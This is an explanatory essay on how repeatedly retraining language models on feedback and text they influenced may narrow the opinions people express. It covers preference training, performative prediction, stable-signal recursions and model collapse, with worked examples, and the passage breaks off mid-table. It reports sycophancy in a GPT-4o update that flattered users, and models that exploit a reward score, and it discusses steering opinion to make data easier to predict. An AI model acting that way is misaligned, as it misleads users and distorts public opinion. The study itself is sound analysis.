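# Repeated retraining on feedback the model has influenced, and whether it narrows the opinions people express

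## How a model's users come to supply its next training data

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the public web (pre-training), and then adjusts it to give useful and acceptable answers (post-training). Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built this way, and their developers update them several times a year. Some of the data for each update comes from people who have spent months reading and rating earlier versions' answers and writing under their influence, so each new model is trained partly on the effects of the old one.

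Repeating this loop many times might narrow the range of opinions people express. If a model leans toward the most common view and its readers adopt that view, the next training set contains more of it, and the next model leans further. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop ends with a few beliefs permanently dominant. But the loop might not narrow opinions, because readers can ignore what they read, developers can filter or balance their data, and different groups of users can pull the model in different directions.

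An *expressed opinion* is anything a person says or writes, or any rating they give, where other people or a system can record it. *Narrowing* is a fall in the range of expressed opinions, either because fewer distinct views remain or because more people express the same few. *Repeated retraining* is the cycle of fitting a model to new data, deploying it, collecting more data and fitting it again.

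### Once round the loop

Suppose thousands of people ask an assistant whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The developer trained the assistant partly on years of people arguing about such charges. It usually opens with cleaner air and shorter journeys and mentions the cost to poorer commuters near the end. Some users press a thumbs-up button, and others see two answers side by side and pick one. A few write letters to the local paper that borrow the assistant's order of points, a sentence, or an argument they had not thought of before. The developer stores the ratings and the chats, and a crawler (a program that copies web pages) collects the letters. All of this can go into the training data for the next version, which then answers the same question for more people.

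European Union rules require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists user data and synthetic data (material generated by a model) among the sources they must describe. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company crawled the web from about March 2013 to May 2026, which includes more than three years of writing since ChatGPT's release. OpenAI says it "may" train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. It also generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on interactions with Astra itself, so any user interactions in the training data came from earlier products. The summary gives no breakdown by source, so outsiders cannot use it to work out how much of the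 training data earlier models had influenced.

From 25 September 2025, Anthropic may also train models on Claude.ai conversations unless the user opts out, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Before then, users had to opt in.

### Preference training

Much of post-training rests on the fact that people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives this as a core reason why the method works. The developer shows a person two answers to the same prompt and records which one the person prefers. From many such comparisons it fits a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual fitting rule, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also teaches, is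 the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A scores $r_A$ and answer B scores $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

so equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73 percent of the time. The developer then has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it close to where it started, since a model that pursues the score without restraint tends to find odd answers that score well and read badly.

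The weight of that penalty affects the range of answers the model gives. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer an answer in favour of road charges, 40 percent prefer one against, and the model gives each answer half the time before tuning. The fitted scores then differ by ln(60/40), about 0.41. Under the standard penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another) with weight *w*, the best-scoring model gives the two answers in the ratio $e^{0.41/w}$ to 1. At a weight of 1, it gives the favoured answer 60 percent of the time, which matches the raters. At a weight of one quarter it gives that answer 84 percent of the time, and at one tenth, 98 percent, although the raters are still split 60 to 40. Real training seldom reaches this exact optimum, and developers reward correctness and safety as well as popularity, so the example shows the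 direction of the pressure but not its size in any product.

Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. A view that appears in none of the answers therefore cannot be chosen.

Developers also want comparisons of their own current model's answers, because models write differently and training is more robust when the preferences are about a closely related model's output. They therefore collect new comparisons as the model changes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's early account of the technique, describes collecting comparisons on the latest model, mixing them with the old ones, retraining the reward model and then the assistant, and repeating the process. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the result to models trained on a fixed dataset. *Iterative Preference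 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says Anthropic did about one round a week. It also reports that Meta's Llama 2 team kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the mixture throughout, so that new data never fully replaced the old.

### Ratings and text

Ratings reach the developer quickly, but they often come from people who are not ordinary users. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that some companies use votes from their products only to compare one model with another. Still, tools for collecting users' votes are common. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, catalogued 32 products that asked their users for feedback, including ChatGPT, Google Search and WhatsApp. The French government runs a public site to collect such votes. According to *compar:IA* (2026),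 people type any prompt they like, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote. The site then reveals the models' names.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, along with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept such behaviour in check. The company began withdrawing the update within days. By then it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training.

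Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has some basis in the ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) scored pairs of answers in an Anthropic dataset on 23 features and found that raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, other things being equal. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that ties were common, the effect varied between datasets, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing was the right thing to do.

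Even where raters do reward agreement, a model that simply agrees with people need not narrow the range of their opinions. If it tells both supporters and opponents of road charges that they are right, the two groups stay as far apart as before, or move further apart. Opinions narrow only when something pulls people toward a shared answer, as in the 60–40 example.

Text that models write returns to training data more slowly than votes do, because it has to wait for the next web crawl, and it is collected without users voting on it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for AI detectors' mistakes. They estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January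 2025. The share was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites and 11.6 percent on the most central ones, so a developer who favours prominent sites collects less of this text.

Detectors can only count text that a model wrote or revised, so they miss its influence on people who read an answer and then write in their own words. Such influence probably does occur. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research in which words that ChatGPT favours rose abruptly in spontaneous human speech, which isn't pasted from a model's answer, within two years of its release. However, people can pick up a word without the view that came with it.

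Text collected from users can introduce a view that no model offered, which a choice between two model answers cannot do. It can also contain a model's sentences presented as a person's, so *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) treats each new training set as a mixture of real data and earlier models' output.

### Answers, expressed opinions and held opinions

A model's answers narrow when it gives fewer distinct views, or the same view more often, to people who ask the same question. Post-training appears to contribute to this narrowing. Xie and Alanwar report a finding that it reduces models' conceptual diversity. But a model can give everyone the same answer while the public disagrees as much as before, and people can express a narrower range of opinions while their private opinions stay the same.

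Social scientists have long had terms for differences between the opinions people express and the ones they hold. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a *spiral of silence*, in which people who think their view is losing support stop voicing it, which makes the view look weaker and leads more of them to stop. The economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for misstating what one wants or thinks because of perceived social pressure.

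*Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) shows the first pattern in simulated agents that gave opinions on a film. Agents that had different personas and could see earlier opinions started out divided, but once one side gained a slight lead, the minority soon went quiet. Agents that could see earlier opinions but had no personas stayed with whichever side dominated at the start. The study covers only what programs output, with no private opinions for comparison, so it illustrates the dynamic but doesn't show how often people follow it.

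Experiments on people can get closer to measuring the opinions they hold. *Technohybridism* (2026) lists one in which people wrote with help from a model that favoured one side of a debate, and both the arguments they wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards shifted. An attitude reported to a researcher is also an expressed opinion, but people have less reason to adjust it than they would in a signed letter to a newspaper.

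The gap between what people believe and what they say matters to the feedback loop because only expressed opinions can enter training data. If opponents of road charges keep quiet, the next model trains on data that contains few of their views, and its users see fewer reasons to object, even though there may be as many opponents as before. This narrowing could reverse quickly once people felt free to speak, but a change in what they believe would probably take longer to undo.

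### Measuring the range

Counting distinct views is the simplest measure, but it treats a view with one supporter like a view with a million. The *effective number of opinions* takes the shares into account. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who express view *i*; the effective number is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

When all views are equally common, it equals the number of views, so five views at 20 percent each give 5. The table also shows the variance, a measure of how far opinions lie from their average, with the five views treated as positions 1 to 5 on a scale from strong support to strong opposition.

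| Percent expressing positions 1 to 5 | Views present | Effective number | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 25, 15, 7, 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 80, 15, 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If opinion moves from the top row to the row below it, the effective number halves, and opinion is then as concentrated as if people held fewer than two equally common views. Rare views have little effect on the measure. Dropping just the 3 percent view from the top row and rescaling the rest lowers the effective number from 3.6 to 3.2. Anyone who cares about small minorities should also report the plain count of views. The result also depends on how the analyst sorts opinions into views, so comparisons over time are meaningful only if the sorting stays the same.

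Narrowing can happen once or compound over successive updates. Suppose, with the same numbers, that a training run cuts the range by a sixth and readers follow the model completely. If people's opinions recover before the next update, or the developer always trains on the same store of older writing, every new model starts from 3.6 and ends at 3.0. If each run starts instead from the opinions that the previous model narrowed, the range falls from 3.6 to 3.0, 2.5, 2.1, and 1.7, toward a floor of 1. Both sequences begin with the same drop, so a before-and-after comparison around one release can't show which is happening.

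Variance and effective number can move in opposite directions. Between the third and fourth rows of the table, an evenly spread public splits into two extreme camps, which most people would call polarization. Variance doubles, while the effective number falls from 5 to 2. A researcher who looked only at variance would report that opinion had spread out, even though three of the five views had disappeared.

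User feedback can push models apart. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic feedback, one from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, the other from the reverse. Across three model families, the paired copies gave different answers to between 12 and 41 percent of 160 unseen survey questions on which the parties disagree, and each copy's answers leaned on average toward its own audience. The 90–10 split is deliberately extreme, and the study measured models' answers, not the opinions of people who read them. In a further test, run once on a smaller model, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population cut the disagreement between the copies from 31.9 percent of questions to 3.8 percent. Pooling feedback reduces polarization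 by making the models answer alike, which also narrows the range of answers they offer readers.

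## Performative prediction: where repeated retraining settles

The example in which the effective number of opinions fell from 3.6 to 1.7 over four updates assumed that every update makes the same cut. In practice the cuts might shrink until the models stop changing, or they might grow. Theorists call the study of such sequences *performative prediction*. A prediction is performative when publishing it changes what it predicts. If a site predicts that a viewer will like a video and puts it at the top of the page, the viewer is more likely to watch it. If a navigation app predicts that a side road will be quiet and sends thousands of drivers there, the road fills up.

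Economists argued about such predictions long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts defeat themselves because people act on them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true, as the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. Suppose that publishing the forecast *p* leads to the outcome *R(p)*, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If *R* has no jumps, then *R(p)* = *p* for at least one *p*, and that forecast comes true when published. This does not show that there is only one such forecast, or that anyone would want its outcome.

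### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. In what follows, θ denotes a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* takes each θ to $D(\theta)$, the distribution of data that people produce after the developer deploys that model. For the assistant that answers questions about road charges, $D(\theta)$ would be the mix of letters, ratings and chats that follows the release of version θ. Ordinary learning theory assumes that $D(\theta)$ is the same for every θ.

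Repeated retraining then has a compact form. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly model θ does on data point *z*. The next model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that followed the current model:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The *sensitivity* of the map, ε, limits how much the data can change with the model. If two models' parameters differ by a distance *d*, the data distributions they lead to differ by at most ε*d*. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference between distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If ε is 0, the model has no influence on the data. In the simplest cases, ε equals the feedback strength *b*.

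The map depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones. In a newer survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) stress that people in this framework always react to a model as if it were the first one deployed. That is a strange assumption for people who have used an assistant for three years, and dropping it changes the results, as the end of this section shows.

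### Stable and optimal models

A *performatively stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already fits the data its own deployment produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss of all models when each is scored on the data that it would itself produce. These sound alike, but Perdomo and colleagues separate them with a biased coin. A feature *X* equals +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is

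$$\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$$

Here μ is the coin's own bias, and the last term is the effect of the model's prediction. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*X*. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and *X* is +1. A model fitted before any deployment predicts a 70 percent chance of heads. Deploying it raises the true rate to 74 percent. The retrained model predicts 74 percent, which raises the rate to 74.8, and with further retraining the sequence settles at 75 percent, where the prediction equals the true rate.

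The optimal model predicts an 83 percent chance of heads, although heads then come up only 77 percent of the time. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which is fitting the existing data, from *steering*, which is changing the data to make it easier to predict. A developer who minimized loss on the data its own model produces would gain from steering, and for opinions that could mean making people more alike. Retraining does not optimize for this gain, since each round treats the latest data as fixed. Even so, heads come up 75 percent of the time at the stable point, compared with 70 percent without the model's influence.

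A developer can check for stability by refitting on current data and seeing whether the result is the same model. Checking for optimality is much harder because it depends on the data that every other model would have led to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts the model. At such a point the model fits its public well, but the data alone can't show whether people already held these views or took them from earlier versions of the model.

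### When retraining converges

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues rests on two properties of the loss. It is *strongly convex* with constant γ if, as the parameters vary, it curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ. It is *smooth* with constant *L* if its slope changes by at most *L* times the change in the data point or in the parameters. (The paper writes β for *L*.) If

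$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{L}$$

then retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most ε*L*/γ.

The proof follows two models through one round of retraining. Let their parameters differ by *d*. By sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most ε*d*. By smoothness, the slopes of the two average losses, taken at the same parameters, differ by at most *L*ε*d*. The best model for each dataset is where the slope is zero, and strong convexity means that a change of *g* in the slope moves that point by at most *g*/γ. The two retrained models are therefore at most (ε*L*/γ)*d* apart. When that factor is below 1, each round brings every pair of models closer together, and by the Banach fixed-point theorem they all converge to a single point. With a factor of one half, ten rounds leave at most a thousandth of the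 original distance. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that for some problems the distance shrinks no faster than this, so a better general rate requires further assumptions.

Perdomo and colleagues also show how retraining can fail when any one assumption goes.

- **Influence too strong.** Use the squared loss, for which *L* and γ are equal, and let the outcome be 1 + εθ. The next model is then 1 + εθ as well. At ε = 1 it rises by 1 every round and no stable point exists. Above 1 there is a stable point, but retraining runs away from it.
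- **No strong convexity.** Let the loss be *y*θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome *y* be εθ. After a positive θ the best next model is −1, and after a negative one it is 1. The models jump between the two ends forever, however small ε is, because nothing stops a tiny change in the data from moving the best model all the way across.
- **No smoothness.** A loss with a sharp kink can produce the same endless swing, again at any positive sensitivity.
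- **A map that jumps.** Let the outcome be 0 when the prediction is at least ½, and 1 when it is lower. Retraining gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

Jumps of this last kind occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where pupils' chance of graduating changes abruptly at the predicted score below which schools step in to help.

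The condition guarantees that retraining converges, but retraining may also converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender with records of 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, in response to the lender's model. A version of retraining that takes one small step per round converged when sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high, although no setting in the experiment met the theoretical condition for that method.

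These results don't directly cover large language models, because the loss of such a model is not strongly convex in its parameters. A later result matters more for developers who keep old data. Khorsandi and colleagues showed, with a different measure of sensitivity, that training on the average of the last two rounds' data raises the limit for convergence from 1 to about 1.15. The gain is small, but it requires only keeping the previous round's data.

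Farina and Perdomo removed all conditions on the distribution map by defining stability for a mixture, in which one of the successive models is chosen at random and deployed. The mixture is stable if no single replacement model would have had a lower loss on the pooled data. They prove that it becomes stable if the developer's method has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the example with the jump, a developer who refits on all the data so far makes predictions ever closer to ½, and the mixture is nearly stable even though the outcomes keep flipping. A single stable model may not exist, and when it does, finding it can be computationally intractable.

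This guarantee compares the developer's loss with the loss of other models on the same data, so it could hold even if people's views swung or narrowed the whole time.

### A signal that the model doesn't move

These convergence results for a single model require the model's influence to be small. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the 2020 paper, allows it to be large but assumes that part of the data, the *stable signal*, would be the same whatever model the developer deployed. On a video site, the stable signal might be the quality of each video, while the rest of what affects viewing comes from the site's own ranking.

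Let *f* be the stable signal for an item, *s* its strength, and $m_t$ the score that the current model gives the item. After deployment the average outcome is $s f+b\,m_t$. Under squared loss the best prediction of an uncertain outcome is its average, so with enough data the retrained model is exactly that:

$$m_{t+1}=s f+b\,m_t$$

A model that retraining leaves unchanged must satisfy $m=sf+bm$, so $m=sf/(1-b)$. Subtracting this value from both sides of the recursion shows that the distance to it shrinks by a factor of $b$ each round.

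With *s* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, the model's influence has nine times the weight of the signal. The fixed point is 0.1*f*/0.1 = *f*, so repeated retraining converges to the signal however biased the first model was. Convergence is slow. After one round, 90 percent of the starting error remains, falling to 48 percent after 7 rounds and 10 percent after 22. At the pace of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o, 22 rounds would take more than four years.

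The result also holds when the site shows some videos a thousand times more often than others, because the recursion applies to each video separately and exposure only changes how much data each one gets. But every video must keep some audience, because if the site stops showing a video, it gets no new data to correct that video's score. The same would be true of a view that people had stopped voicing. Hardt derives a similar result for training on mixtures of real and generated text, which the next section covers.

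### When feedback is one or more

At *b* = 1 the recursion adds *sf* every round, so the scores grow without limit. Above 1 they also grow without limit, and the first model permanently affects their pattern across items. With *s* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.5, the scores grow by about half each round, and their pattern approaches that of the first model plus 0.2 times the signal, so an early bias permanently outweighs the signal.

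*Regularization*, a penalty on large scores, prevents this. In ordinary machine learning it keeps a model from fitting noise, but here it holds back the model's effect on its own data. If the developer adds δ times the squared score to the loss, the recursion becomes

$$m_{t+1}=\frac{s f+b\,m_t}{1+\delta}$$

and it converges whenever *b*, if positive, is less than 1 + δ. Setting δ to twice *b* is always enough. With *b* = 1.5 and δ = 3, each round leaves 37.5 percent of the error, and the scores settle at 0.04*f*. They are far too small, but they rank the items as the signal does. A developer who knows *b* can convert them into the stable point of the original, unpenalized loss. That is not always a good idea. For *b* = 1.5 the original stable point is −0.2*f*, which ranks every item backwards.

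The penalty in preference training, described earlier, works differently. It holds the model close to a reference model, not close to zero. Put into the same recursion, a pull toward the previous model slows the movement down but never reverses a runaway. A pull toward the first model $m_0$ does produce convergence, to a different place:

$$\frac{s f+\delta m_0}{1+\delta-b}$$

With *s* = 0.1, *b* = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the result lies halfway between the signal and the first model, so the anchor that stops the drift also keeps half of the original slant. This is a simplified sketch, because the penalty in language-model training acts on probabilities, not squared scores.

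When only the ranking matters, the developer can *normalize* the scores, rescaling the whole set to a fixed overall size after each fit and before deployment. Hardt measures the remaining error as the angle between the model's scores and the signal, treating both as vectors with one dimension per item. Each round multiplies the tangent of half that angle by at most *b*/(*s* + *b*), which is below 1 for any positive feedback. The only exception is when the first model's scores point exactly opposite to the signal. Convergence can be very slow. With *s* = 0.1 and *b* = 5, reducing the error tenfold takes about 116 rounds.

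When the model influences some patterns of scores more strongly than others, retraining with normalization needs a further condition to converge to the signal. Hardt's proof requires the feedback on every other pattern to be weaker than the signal's strength, *s*, plus the feedback on the signal itself. Suppose that *s* is 0.1, feedback on the signal is 0.5, and feedback on an unrelated pattern, such as a preference for confident wording, is 0.9. Since 0.9 is more than 0.6, a slight lean toward confident wording grows, and the normalized model settles with a weight of 0.25 on the signal and 0.97 on the unrelated pattern. Without normalization, the same model would have converged to the signal because both feedbacks are below 1, but rescaling keeps restoring the unrelated pattern.

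### From scores to opinions

Several of these assumptions fit opinions poorly. For one, a model probably doesn't influence all views equally. People may defer to it on the details of tax law and ignore it on abortion. Hardt allows *b* to differ between items, and each item then settles at its own value of *sf*/(1 − *b*). Suppose the signal contributes 0.3 to one argument about road charges and 0.4 to another, so the second is stronger on its merits. If *b* is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, they settle at 1.0 and 0.8, which leaves the weaker argument with the higher value.

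| Model | First argument (signal 0.3, *b* = 0.7) | Second argument (signal 0.4, *b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After round 2 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| After round 3 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| After round 4 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Settled | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Both scores start at zero in this example, and their order flips only at the fourth round, so an audit after the third would have found nothing wrong. Any regularization strength δ above 0.3 restores the right order at the settled point here, because a heavier penalty reduces the effect of the differences in *b*. However, the developer would have to know that the differences exist. A later section discusses estimating *b* from successive models.

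The signal may also change over time, for example when news changes what people think. If *b* stays safely below 1 + δ, the first model's influence still fades with retraining. The retrained models then follow the changing signal and may not settle.

A larger difficulty is that the recursion tracks one score per item, whereas narrowing concerns how people are spread across views. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* claims only that the ranking is preserved, not the absolute numbers. The ranking of two views would stay the same even if public opinion went from a 60–40 split to 98–2.

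We can calculate the spread using the paper's version for choices among several options. Each view has a score, and the share of people who express it is proportional to the exponential of that score, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores behind people's choices after deployment are their own scores plus *b* times the model's, the same recursion holds under cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The scores settle at people's own scores divided by 1 − *b*, so positive feedback widens every gap in score between a popular view and a less popular one. The table applies this to the public from the earlier example. The row for *b* = 0, where the model has no influence, matches that example.

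| Feedback *b* | Percent expressing each view at the stable point | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40, 25, 18, 11, 6 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 50, 25, 15, 7, 3 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 59, 23, 12, 4, 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 73, 18, 7, 1, 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 93, 6, 0.8, 0.04, 0.001 | 1.3 |

Every row is stable, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. All five views survive in the same order, but convergence does not prevent narrowing. At *b* = 0.75, opinion is almost as concentrated as if everyone agreed. In this model, the narrowing is limited for each value of *b* below 1, but it can still be severe. Feedback can also widen the range of opinion, as in the top row, where people react against the model and the less common views gain.

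The narrowing in the table comes from the assumption that the model's influence is added to people's own views. If influence instead replaced part of those views, so that people's scores were (1 − *b*) times their own plus *b* times the model's, the model would settle at their original scores and nothing would narrow. The first assumption fits a reader who learns that most people favour road charges and counts that as a further reason to favour them. The second fits a reader who moves part of the way toward the model's estimate of where opinion lies. We can't tell from the mathematics which kind of reader is more common.

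Even the second kind of reader is a problem if private opinion moves. Hardt's signal has to stay the same whatever the model does. That is plausible for a video's quality, but much less so for a person's view of road charges after a year of asking an assistant about them. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, model a population with memory, where each round's data depend on the current model and the previous round's data. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the model's prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so each outcome is 1 plus 2ε times the previous one. Retraining therefore converges only if ε is below ½, whereas without memory it would converge for any ε below 1. At ε = 0.6, the gap between successive models grows by a fifth every round.

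Brown and colleagues prove that retraining still converges when the population's dependence on its own past and on the model is weak enough. Opinions may not meet that condition, since most people's views this year depend heavily on their views last year. Suppose that in each round private opinion moves a fraction *k* of the way toward the model, while the model follows the earlier recursion with *s* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9. The two still converge to each other, but they meet at

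$$\frac{s\,f_0+k\,m_0}{s+k}$$

where $f_0$ is the original opinion and $m_0$ the first model. If *k* is 0.01, so that people move only 1 percent of the way each round, 9 percent of the original gap between the model and the public ends up as a lasting change in opinion. If *k* is 0.1, half of it does. The final model fits the final opinions exactly, and a developer who looked only at that fit would conclude that retraining had found what people thought all along.

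## Retraining on recycled text and the loss of rare views

The calculations so far assumed that each model had unlimited data and fitted it perfectly, so a view could become rarer but never quite disappear. Real models are trained on a finite number of texts and don't reproduce their proportions exactly. When earlier models wrote some of those texts, each new model inherits their errors and adds its own. This is usually called *model collapse*, though researchers disagree about what the term covers. It can narrow the range of opinions because a rare view may be missing from the next training set by chance, and because a model may give likely answers more often than they appear in its data.

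### Views that drop out by chance

Suppose 1 percent of a model's texts about road charges express a certain view, and the next model trains on 100 texts drawn at random from the full set. The chance that none of the 100 expresses the view is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent. With 1,000 texts, it is about 1 in 23,000. As a rule of thumb, a view expressed in one text out of *M* has a 37 percent chance of being missing from a sample of *M* texts. If each model trains only on the previous one's output, a view that drops out never comes back, because a model can't learn a view that its data don't contain.

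Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that if each model copies the proportions in its sample exactly, every text eventually expresses the same view. This narrowing happens by chance alone and favours no view, because each view's probability of being the survivor equals its starting share. In a 60–40 split, the minority view has a 40 percent chance of becoming the only one.

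Collapse to a single view is also very slow when samples are large. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of the research on collapse, that the expected number of rounds before one view remains grows with the number of texts and with the entropy of the starting shares. For two views, it is about twice the number of texts times the entropy. A 60–40 split with 1,000 texts per round would last about 1,350 rounds, or 270 years at five updates a year. The public web holds around a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and they argue that on that scale people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

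That is convincing for language as a whole, but whether a particular opinion survives depends on the number of texts about its subject. If only 300 letters discuss a city's road charges and 1 percent of them express a certain view, a fresh sample of 300 has a 5 percent chance of not including that view, however many tokens the developer collects on other subjects. Rare views on local questions or in small languages are therefore more likely to be lost than those on national controversies.

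Using larger samples in later rounds helps if the sample size grows fast enough. On average, a round that samples *M* texts reduces the chance that two randomly chosen texts disagree by a fraction 1/*M*. With 100 texts every round, 63 percent of the disagreement is gone after 100 rounds. If the number starts at 100 and doubles each round, the total loss never exceeds about 2 percent. Adding a constant number of texts to the sample each round isn't enough, because the losses get smaller but still add up without limit. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves a similar result for two simple statistical models, in which collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the developer retains them.

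### Likely answers that become likelier

A larger sample does nothing about the other mechanism. Suppose a model learns that 80 percent of texts favour road charges and 20 percent oppose them, but when it writes, it raises the odds to the power 1.1. The odds of 4 to 1 become 4.6 to 1, so 82 percent of its texts are in favour. Nobody would notice that in one generation. If the next model learns only from those texts and does the same, the odds after ten generations are

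$$4^{1.1^{10}}=4^{2.59}\approx 36$$

which is a split of about 97 to 3. For the public in the first section, with shares of 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3 percent, ten generations of the same treatment leave 82, 14, 4, 0.5 and 0.06 percent. The effective number of opinions falls from 3.6 to 1.8. In this case the outcome is predictable, because the most common view gains in every round.

Several ordinary design choices have this effect. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how varied a model's choices are, and a value below 1 raises the odds of each choice to a power above 1. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable, has a stronger effect of the same kind. Preference training can also sharpen a split, as in the 60–40 example in the first section.

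*The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 language models and describes rare answers as "dormant", meaning that the models have learned the words but seldom use them. A request for something unusual brings out the most common unusual answer. In the three model families with intermediate versions to compare, the largest step toward conformity came when developers fine-tuned on example answers, and it favoured answers the original model already tended to give. A developer who trains on a model's output collects only what it writes, so dormant views are almost entirely missing from the next generation's data.

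### Replacing data and keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse famous with their 2024 paper in *Nature*, though its main language experiment is now mainly of historical interest. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then used the tuned model to generate a dataset of the same size with a five-way beam search, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28 when the training data included none of the original data. When they added back a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation, they saw only minor degradation. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list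 of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, which is the narrowing expected from beam search. They also produced some text that the first model would never have generated. Each generation combined finite data, imperfect fitting and beam search, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Schaeffer and colleagues add that in an earlier version of the paper, perplexity rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's.

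The main objection was that the design discarded earlier data after each training run, which developers don't do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new synthetic data to everything already collected. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write as much text as the original set contained. Error on held-out stories rose with each generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Because accumulation also means training on more text, they ran a version in which the synthetic data grew just as fast but the original stories were removed. The models still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement.

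When a model estimates a single average, each round of sampling adds random error. The table shows the total squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| What the developer trains on | After 10 models | After 100 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 10 | 100 | none |
| Latest model's output only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
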